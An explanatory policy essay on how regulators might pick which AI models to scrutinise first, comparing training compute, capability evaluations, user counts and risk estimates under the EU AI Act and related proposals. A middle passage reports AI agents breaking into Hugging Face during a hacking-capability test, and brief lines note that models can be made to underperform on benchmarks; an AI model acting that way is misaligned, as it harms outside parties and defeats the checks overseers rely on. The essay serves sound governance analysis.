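# Choosing which AI models to examine first: training compute, capability evaluations and user counts as regulatory filters

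## The metrics and the stages of a model's life

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same language model may answer questions in a chatbot, write software at a bank and summarise case notes at a hospital. Developers release far more of these models than any public authority could study in depth, and most are very unlikely to cause society-wide harm. A law aimed at the few that might cause such harm needs an initial filter, which is a first test applied to all models to decide which of them get closer scrutiny.

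The four metrics most often discussed for such a test are how much computation went into training a model, how risky experts judge it to be, what it can do when tested, and how many people use it. It is still unclear which of these, alone or in pairs, can identify the models to examine first while being cheap to measure and available early in a model's life.

### Why the law singles out a few models

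The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the clearest example of a law that sorts models in this way. Its definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model "displays significant generality", which a company cannot easily check for its own product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs only one task.

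Every provider, roughly the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must produce some documents, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of a much smaller group of models, those with "systemic risk", have heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

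*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives two reasons for concentrating on the most capable models. First, many abilities, such as automated hacking, have harmful uses as well as good ones. Second, people are likely to use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so more is at stake when it fails.

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread from the model into the products that other companies build on it. How these requirements fit together is disputed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. The Commission classifies a model as posing systemic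 risk once it has high-impact capabilities, and leaves the provider to argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act's category of "high-risk" AI systems depends mainly on what a system is for, with hiring, policing and migration control among the listed uses. Systemic risk is a separate category, for models that people can adapt to almost any use.

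### Four things to measure

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts these numbers to improve its output. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. It measures a total, not a speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

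A **risk estimate** is a judgement of how likely a model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Insurers make a similar estimate when they price cover for a house beside a river, but they have decades of flood claims to work from. People who estimate the risk of an AI model have little history to use and must first think of what could go wrong.

A **capability evaluation** is a test of what a trained model can do. It may be a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, or weeks of probing by specialists ("red-teaming"). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, draws a parallel with toy safety testing. US law limits lead in the parts of a toy that a child can reach to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory tests for it. The AI counterpart of that limit is a capability threshold,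 a level of tested ability above which further duties or safeguards apply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets this threshold where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.

A **user count** is the number of people or businesses that use a model, or a service that runs on it, over a stated period. EU law already applies stricter rules to online platforms that have at least 45 million monthly active users in the Union. The count is narrower than a model's reach, which also includes everyone who encounters the model inside another company's product, perhaps without knowing it.

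These measures are easy to confuse with one another, and capability is especially easy to confuse with risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes testing what a model can do from a full risk assessment. Risk also depends on how a model is secured and used, so a mediocre model that gives medical advice to millions of people can pose more risk than one with alarming abilities that is kept on a well-guarded server.

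### From the plan to the modified copy

A model's life begins with planning, and the largest training runs need so many chips that the developer must decide well in advance how many to use and for how long. The Commission relies on this planning when it expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the large run starts. If the estimate exceeds the EU's threshold, they must send a notification within two weeks, even though the model does not yet exist.

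The next stage is the first large training run, or pre-training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. For legal purposes, the Commission considers the model's lifecycle to begin with this run and to include whatever the same company does to the model afterwards.

Post-training, the training after that run, includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a score for each answer steers the model towards better ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while for models up to 2024, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute of the main run.

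Staff often use a finished model before anyone outside the company does. The AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the model runs processes that are essential to a product for outsiders or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Some dangers also exist before release, since a thief can steal a model that has no customers.

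A developer may release a model as a chatbot, a phone app, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests, or a file of parameters that anyone can download. A developer that hosts its own model can see the traffic, but once people have downloaded the parameters, it may have little idea who is using them.

A model may or may not come to be widely used. Later modifications often come from another company that fine-tunes the model for its own purposes. The Commission would normally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and in 2025 it thought few modifications were that large.

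The table sets out what a developer, and through the developer a regulator, can know at each point.

| Stage | Training compute | Capabilities | Risk | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate from the planned hardware or the model's design | Forecasts only, and unreliable ones | Expert judgement about a model that does not exist | Nothing beyond a business plan |
| First large training run | A running total, then a near-final figure | Early tests on the half-trained model | Judgement with a little more to go on | None |
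| Post-training | The earlier total plus the new training | Benchmarks and expert probing of the nearly finished model | Estimates that can draw on test results | None, or a sales forecast |
| Internal use | Known | Formal tests plus what staff notice at work | Theft and misbehaviour inside the company come into view | Employees |
| Release | Known | Test results, as good as the testing was | An assessment for a known form of release and known safeguards | A forecast, better if the model goes into an existing product |
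| Wide use | Unchanged unless training continues | Users find abilities that the tests missed | Evidence from real incidents | A count for hosted services, guesswork for downloaded models |
| Later modification | The original total plus the modifier's own | May have changed, so old results may mislead | May have changed with the abilities and the setting | Spread over versions that the first developer may not know about |

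Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". They conclude that a company can prepare if it learns early that the rules will cover it, and that a rule cannot sensibly make demands on a stage that is already over. For example, a company that discovers only after release that it has crossed a threshold can no longer change how it handled the training data. In the planning row, compute is the only entry that is a usable number. The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent.

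### What a threshold sets off

A legal threshold is a fixed value that a regulator compares with some quantity, applying more scrutiny to those above it than to those below. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such thresholds are common. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets extra attention from the Federal Reserve, and a business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue can be exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

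Crossing a threshold can trigger notification, testing or safeguards, and their costs differ greatly. Notification costs the least. Under the EU rule, the company sends the Commission the compute figure, to two significant digits, and explains how it arrived at it. Testing costs more because thorough capability evaluations take skilled people and time. Safeguards can cost the most because a company may have to harden its computer systems or change the product before release. In the EU, the same threshold triggers all three.

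Two legal devices make the threshold less rigid. The first is a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats a model as risky once it passes the threshold unless its developer shows otherwise. The EU's compute threshold works this way. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument, and the Commission will not accept added safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The second device is designation, a regulator's decision that a particular model or service falls under the rules, which allows the Commission to apply them to a model below the threshold.

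Even so, some models will be misclassified, because risk rises gradually and a threshold is a sharp cut. The filter can miss a model of concern (a false negative) or select a harmless one for scrutiny (a false positive).

The EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk excludes the protein-design model ESM3, perhaps wrongly. ESM3's training took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because its protein-design abilities are state of the art. Whether a protein model is general-purpose at all is debatable, since the Commission's rule of thumb mentions only language, images and video. The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP needlessly includes the speech transcriber discussed earlier, so someone has to check what that model does and then exclude it.

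Lowering the threshold results in fewer missed models but more needless inclusions, and raising it does the reverse. The harm from a needless inclusion depends on the duties it triggers. If the developer of a harmless model only has to fill in a form, they lose an afternoon.

### Five questions for a rule-maker

Heim and Koessler break the design of such a rule into five questions, each of which depends on the others:

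1. Which risks should the rule counter? Their example is large-scale harm to society.
2. Which models could pose those risks? Here, advanced general-purpose models.
3. Which metric corresponds to the features that make those models risky? Training compute is one answer.
4. At which value of the metric do models start to pose the risks? A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used 10^26 operations.
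5. Which duties should apply above that value? Reporting, model evaluation and risk assessment are candidates.

The answer to the first question can change everything that follows. If the worry is unfair treatment of job applicants, the compute used to train the model hardly matters, and the rule should depend on what employers use the software for. If the worry is copyright, a compute threshold doesn't help, because models of every size carry the risk. Bommasani and colleagues also tie the choice of metric to the legislator's purpose. A legislator who wants to spare start-ups can use employee counts or revenue, one who fears misuse of a dangerous ability can use test results, and one who fears disruption from mass adoption can use measures of a model's impact.

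The choice of metric also limits which duties a regulator should impose. Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder metric should lead to cheaper and less final requirements, and that costly, definitive ones should wait for a metric that tracks risk more closely. For example, a metric may be good enough for deciding who has to notify the regulator but far too rough for deciding whether a company must rebuild its security.

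## What a first filter must do

If a metric is too rough to decide how a company must protect its model, why use it at all? A regulator could skip the rough test and examine every model properly. The usual case against doing so has four steps:

1. Close scrutiny costs too much to apply to every model.
2. Some harms can occur before a model's release.
3. So the first test must be cheap, and a regulator must be able to apply it early.
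4. A cruder metric should trigger lighter duties.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute on roughly these grounds, but none of the four steps refers to compute, so the same argument could support a different metric.

### The cost of examining every model

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked whether regulation should depend on the computation used to develop a model, or whether officials should "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that without a threshold, developers would have to run slow and expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which the largest companies could afford but many start-ups could not. The article concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter misses, but it would also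 require thousands of evaluations of models that nobody had reason to fear.

A government could take the burden off start-ups by paying for the tests itself, but finding the testers would be harder. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise, and that no mature industry of independent evaluators existed. Bommasani and colleagues heard similar complaints a year later from people who commented on their draft.

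An invented example gives a sense of the sums. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year, a full evaluation costs 500,000 euros, and a check of training compute costs 1,000 euros. Evaluating every model would cost 1,000 million euros. Now suppose the regulator checks the compute of all 2,000 and passes only 40 on to full evaluation:

2,000 × €1,000 + 40 × €500,000 = €2 million + €20 million = €22 million

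The filter saves 978 million euros. But if one of the 1,960 models it lets through is dangerous, the filter pays only when that model does less than 978 million euros of harm.

This somewhat weakens the case for filters. The laws in question address society-wide harm, and a model that can cause such harm could easily do more than a billion euros of damage. Missing one model that did so would cancel the savings from filtering.

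This calculation overstates the case for universal testing because it assumes that a full evaluation misses nothing and that finding the danger is enough to prevent the harm. If a full evaluation caught the dangerous model only 70 percent of the time, testing everything would avert 70 percent of the harm on average, and the break-even point would rise to about 1,400 million euros. If the model had only a one in ten chance of ever doing the harm, the harm would have to be ten times as large before universal testing paid for itself.

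The regulator can also choose a number of evaluations between 40 and 2,000. Lowering the threshold so that 200 models go forward would cost another 80 million euros, which is worth spending if the dangerous model is among the extra 160 and the harm exceeds that amount. So a regulator who worries about missed models has reason to lower the threshold well before there is reason to abolish it.

A better objection to the first step than the one about missed models is that few companies build the most advanced ("frontier") models, so regulators could test everything those companies make and leave everyone else alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says "only a few" companies are capable of frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year. If there were five such companies with two runs each, fully evaluating all ten models would cost 5 million euros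 at the invented price, less than a quarter of the cost of the filter. The developers could afford it, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

The objection is right that testing frontier models is affordable, because there are few frontier developers, but a regulator still needs a way to find those developers. A fixed list of companies would miss a newcomer, perhaps until its first advanced model was already on sale, and would include every small model that a listed company makes for phones or spam filters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* itself selects frontier training runs with a compute threshold that rises over time so that only a few systems exceed it.

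### Harm before release

Theft is the simplest way for an unreleased model to cause harm. Someone who copies the model's parameters, or weights, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The weights become worth stealing once training has given the model its abilities, which may be well before the public hears of it. Heim and Koessler therefore want strong security during large training runs. A company can arrange this only if it knows before the run that the rules will apply.

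Accidents can also happen before release. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data for download, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported the break-in the following month. No customer misuse was involved, and a filter based on user counts would have missed the models because they had no users yet.

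The break-in also suggests that some precautions need to come before testing. The agents were undergoing a capability evaluation, the kind of close scrutiny a filter should lead to. If such a test can do damage, the developer needs to contain the model before the test starts, and a regulator who wants to ensure this has to rely on information available by then.

To prevent large and irreversible harms, a regulator needs to act before a model is released, even if the harm itself would come later. Heim and Koessler point out that when a regulator halts a model after a series of incidents, the harm from those incidents remains. Nor can anyone recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters. Still, many harms arise only through use, as when an employer's hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, and a filter applied after release could limit the damage.

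Precautions also take time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may need considerable resources and a long lead time to prepare for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before release. If a warning comes only when the model is finished, the company may have to choose between a costly delay and a release without adequate protection.

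### Features of a good metric

The first letter of a model's name is cheap to check and available early, but it would make a useless filter. Heim and Koessler look for six features in a metric:

- It rises and falls with risk.
- It is easy to measure.
- It is hard to circumvent. A developer should not be able to lower the value without also making the model less capable.
- Developers can measure it before they build the model, or at least before they release it.
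- Outsiders can verify it, ideally without learning trade secrets.
- It rises with the cost of the model, so that the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

They rate eleven metrics on these features, and add a rating for how often a regulator would have to update a threshold based on each. They call the result a "first-pass ranking", and the ratings are their own judgements. These are the ratings for the four metrics that come up most often:

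| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Number of users | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | High |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Measurable before development and release | Yes | Before release, but not before development | Sometimes before release, but not before development | Yes |
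| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Updates needed | Medium | Medium | High (a drawback) | Low |

Correlation with risk matters most in a first filter, and training compute is a mediocre indicator of risk. The advantages of compute are practical, such as being easy to measure and available early.

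Risk estimates have the opposite profile. They correlate best with risk, and they get a "yes" in the timing row because experts can estimate the risk of a model that nobody has built yet. They fail as a first filter because a respectable estimate takes far too much work to repeat for thousands of models. A quick guess would take little work, but it would lose the close correlation with risk that justifies the high rating.

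Capability evaluations also come late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler rate them "medium" for ease of measurement, which seems generous given that they elsewhere call evaluating capabilities "very challenging". But the rating has to cover everything from a standard benchmark to weeks of expert probing, and the cost of these varies enormously.

In the invented example, with 40 models going forward, any first test that costs less than 490,000 euros per model would be cheaper overall than evaluating everything. But the test must also be affordable for the 1,960 developers whose models turn out to need no further study, and that sets a much lower limit. A university group can absorb a charge of 1,000 euros, whereas a charge of 100,000 might stop it from releasing its model.

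Suppose a basic set of benchmarks cost 20,000 euros per model. Running it on all 2,000 models and then fully evaluating 40 would cost 60 million euros, 38 million more than with the compute check. If the benchmarks caught the dangerous model that the compute check missed, the extra money would be well spent if that model would have caused more than 38 million euros of harm. Price alone therefore doesn't rule out cheap benchmarks as the first test, but they come too late if the aim is to have security in place during the training run. A developer could also make a model do badly on the benchmarks without making it less capable in practice.

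Bommasani and colleagues use a shorter list of practical criteria for choosing a threshold. Besides determination time, they consider how hard a quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. They stress that people must also agree on how to measure it, because disputes over the method can stall implementation. They require the metric to fit the law's purpose, whereas Heim and Koessler require it to correlate with risk. Their criteria do not include resistance to circumvention or correlation with cost, although they discuss costs elsewhere.

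External checking matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a rule does not cover them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule that leaves this decision to companies may achieve little because so few comply, citing experience with such an AI rule in New York.

The two works differ on which metric outsiders can check best. Heim and Koessler rate compute above capability evaluations, since a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to reproduce test results, whereas checking compute may require the ability to monitor the developer's machines. Each view is right for some outsiders. A cloud provider can count the operations, though there may be no cloud provider if the developer owns its data centre. A university researcher with ordinary access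 to the model can only repeat the test.

Researchers have not settled on a metric either. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three positions on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them if regulators design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only alongside a measure more closely tied to risk. The paper also criticizes policymakers for seriously considering only a few of the possible metrics.

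*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts as the technology improves, so nobody has to keep revising a numerical threshold. But a developer planning a training run cannot be sure whether the resulting model will meet it. That is a serious defect for a regulator who wants security in place during training, though it hardly matters to an auditor who arrives once the model exists.

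### Why the first duties should be light

The cost of wrongly including a harmless model depends on what crossing the threshold requires. Suppose that 38 of the 40 models above the compute threshold in the invented example are harmless. If crossing it leads to a full evaluation, including those 38 costs 19 million euros. If each developer must instead rebuild its security for 10 million euros, including them costs 380 million, which wipes out a large part of the filter's savings. Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so that fewer harmless models are caught.

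However, a model could be stolen, so a company needs good security before anyone can test what the model does, and good security is expensive. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold may trigger a few such precautions, as long as the company can drop them if later tests show that the model doesn't need them. This is sensible, but it only partly limits the waste, because a company can stop paying guards and monitoring staff but can't recover what it spent on a hardened data centre.

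They allow another exception where the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. Their example is firms that rent out computing power. Heim has proposed requiring the largest of these to check who their customers are, as banks do, based on a compute threshold alone. The fourth step is therefore best read as a default, which a regulator can depart from when delay would be dangerous or very few companies would bear the cost.

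A light duty can also have large effects. The 2023 US executive order required developers above its threshold to report how they protected their model weights and what their safety tests had found, but it did not require them to secure the weights or run the tests. Heim and Koessler think it pushed companies to do both anyway, since none would want to tell the government that it had done nothing.

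Other areas of law have used a rough test followed by a closer look for years. Heim and Koessler mention data protection and the EU's rules for very large online platforms, where the number of users determines which platforms must assess risks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that process personal data "on a large scale" to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people whose data they process. Member states decide what counts as large. Most base their thresholds on the number of people whose data an organisation handles, but they have chosen different numbers, so the same database can count as large in one country but not in another.

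Crossing the threshold leads to an assessment, which comes before the choice of safeguards. Unlike an AI developer, though, a hospital planning a patient database knows roughly how many people it will serve.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does something similar with contaminated land. Under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, investigators compare the concentration of each chemical with a published screening level. The user's guide to EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)* places this comparison early in an investigation, when investigators are still deciding what to study. The agency calculates the levels from toxicity data and standard assumptions about how people come into contact with the chemical, without using information about the particular site.

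A reading below the level generally means no further study is needed, provided the assumptions fit the site. A reading above it suggests that someone should look more closely, but according to EPA's FAQ, it does not automatically make the site "dirty" or trigger a clean-up. EPA's *Ecotox Thresholds* (1996), a bulletin about harm to plants and animals, similarly defines its thresholds as concentrations concerning enough to justify further investigation.

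The agency has also faced problems that AI regulators are likely to meet. It expects to update its human-health levels about twice a year. When a site contains several chemicals, it recommends a stricter table based on a tenth of the usual hazard limit, because substances that each pass the ordinary test may exceed the limit together. The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the former US order apply to one model at a time, with no such correction when a company combines several models in one product.

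In 2001 guidance on ecological risk, the EPA warned that some substances may do harm at concentrations too low for standard laboratory methods to measure reliably. When the laboratory finds nothing, an investigator therefore needs further evidence, such as better data or modelling, before declaring "no risk". Similarly, a model's falling below a compute threshold gives the regulator a reason to examine other models first, but doesn't prove that the model is safe.

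## Training compute as the first filter

A regulator who sorts models by training compute needs a figure for each model before training starts. Developers can supply one because training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters and the amount of training data, both of which they choose while planning.

### Calculating the figure

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate for a language model is:

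training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work the computer does on each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a planned model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

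That is more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. If the planned model had 200 billion parameters but used 50 billion for each token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. An outsider who knew only the advertised size would overestimate the compute by a factor of four.

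The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × top speed per chip × share of top speed achieved

Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so the last term is usually well below 1. If 25,000 of the A100 chips described earlier ran at 40 percent of their top speed for 89 days, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the same as the planned run. The main risk in this calculation is assuming the wrong number format. Newer chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so an inspector who knows the chips and dates but not the format could be wrong by a factor of two.

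Heim and Koessler prefer to count operations from the model's design, but they don't think the exact method is critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent error equals just over two months of growth, though the error still matters to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

A regulator can estimate training compute from the parameters and tokens a developer reports, then check the result against an estimate based on the chips and hours its cloud provider reports. The two estimates should roughly agree. But the provider's records also cover failed runs, experiments and perhaps paying customers' traffic, so someone must still work out which hours went into which model. If a developer owns its data centres, the regulator would need access to its logs.

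For now, developers report their own training compute figures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let METR review confidential internal data and interview its staff about the pace of its research. Anthropic then redacted much of the resulting report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. An audit of training compute could follow this precedent, with the inspector seeing the logs and the public seeing only the result.

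### From compute to loss

Training compute is useful as a filter because it correlates indirectly with risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, which is impossible for real text because what people write is not entirely predictable.

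Researchers have found that loss falls with training compute along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law. A simple version is:

loss = floor + a ÷ compute^b

The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. Researchers fit the constants a and b to the results of many training runs. If b were 0.15, ten times as much compute would close about 29 percent of the gap between a model's loss and the floor.

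But the constants apply only to a particular design and training recipe, and better data or a better algorithm gives a lower loss for the same compute. Using figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He does not give the share of each, and a regulator with only the compute figures could not work it out.

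If compute matters because it lowers loss, a regulator might do better to measure loss directly. Pachocki makes a similar proposal, that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. One difficulty he lists is serious for a regulator. Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. Microsoft published a comparable figure for one of its models, 0.819, but the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it could do so only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and its model splits text into tokens in the same way.

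Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first training run, but a flawed basis for a limit. One problem is that developers could manipulate the figure once it became a target, according to a summary of his article in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Compute has an advantage here, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model.

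### From loss to capability

OpenAI's figures link lower loss to new abilities. OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and says the model could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. A regulator who knew the loss of an unfinished model could therefore expect it to be better than the last one, but would not know whether it would be better at algebra or at hacking.

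Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further, because it can make a model far more capable without changing the loss from the first training run. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss after the first run | Capability score |
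|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

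Reinforcement learning after the first training run is a bigger problem for loss than for compute as a filter. Loss measured at the end of the first run cannot reflect this later training, but a compute total can include it if the rule requires that.

### From capability to risk

More capable models bring more risk through misuse and wider use, as Heim and Koessler argue, but capability is only a rough guide to either risk. A model that excels at pure mathematics may not help a poisoner. The harm a capable model does also depends on its safeguards, on how many people want to misuse it, and on how well hospitals, banks and police forces cope with the misuse.

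Imperfect correlations weaken further when they are chained together. Suppose each of the three had a strength of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and that compute affected risk only through this chain. In the simplest statistical model, the correlation between compute and risk would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The numbers are invented, but they show how Heim and Koessler can defend compute as a filter while calling it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. A filter has to separate a frontier model from a spam detector whose training took a millionth of the compute, not rank all models correctly, and compute does that well. It works less well for models within about a factor of ten of the threshold.

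### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that compute thresholds as governments were using them were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She held that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete. Her evidence included small models that outperformed much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon 180B from the previous year.

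That example is a little less damaging than it looks. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on some 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. Still, getting a better model with a fifth of the compute within about a year is a large change of the kind Hooker warned about.

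Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified some real challenges but paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for and described the existing rules inaccurately. Crossing a threshold mostly obliges a company to report, test and assess, so a false alarm is easy to correct. They also expected efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk.

The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since a later test can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach a later test, so the filter fails even at the limited purpose its defenders claim for it. Whether Hooker was right therefore depends largely on how fast dangerous capabilities are appearing in models below the thresholds, and there is much more evidence on that now than in 2024.

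### Compute outside the first training run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute of the first large training run, for three reasons. First, the scaling laws that justify a compute threshold describe performance as a function of that run's compute. Second, in the large models they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent more compute, and at most about 14 percent. Third, companies fine-tune the same model many times, often without the original developer's involvement, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring.

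The 1 percent figure is the most outdated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how, after GPT-4, developers made little progress in scaling up the first training run. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon quietly retired it. Developers instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL) to existing models, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

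Reinforcement learning can consume a lot of compute because the model practises each task over and over. Dwarkesh, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, puts it at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If a model with 200 billion active parameters made 1,000 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, writing them would take:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 1,000 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

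The multiplier is 2 here because the model is only producing text. Learning from the attempts would take more compute. If the first run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only that run would put the model below the EU's threshold. Adding the compute used to generate the attempts would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even before the learning is counted.

The scaling-law argument for counting only the first training run is also weaker than it was. The classic laws describe that run, but they are less useful to a regulator now that it accounts for a shrinking share of what makes models capable. The practical objection to counting repeated fine-tuning still holds for other companies that adapt a finished model, but not for the original developer, who knows how many chips it used for reinforcement learning. A sensible count therefore now includes all the compute the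 original developer uses to develop the model before release. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text that precedes its articles, already take this approach and mention synthetic data generation and fine-tuning alongside the first run.

The broader count is harder to predict, however. A developer can plan the first training run months ahead, but may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it sees what the model can do. An early estimate would have to be a ceiling, and the developer would have to promise to report any compute use above it.

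Even a complete count of training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. A 200-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens uses about 2 × 10^14 operations. If the same model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve problems it otherwise could not, although its training compute is unchanged.

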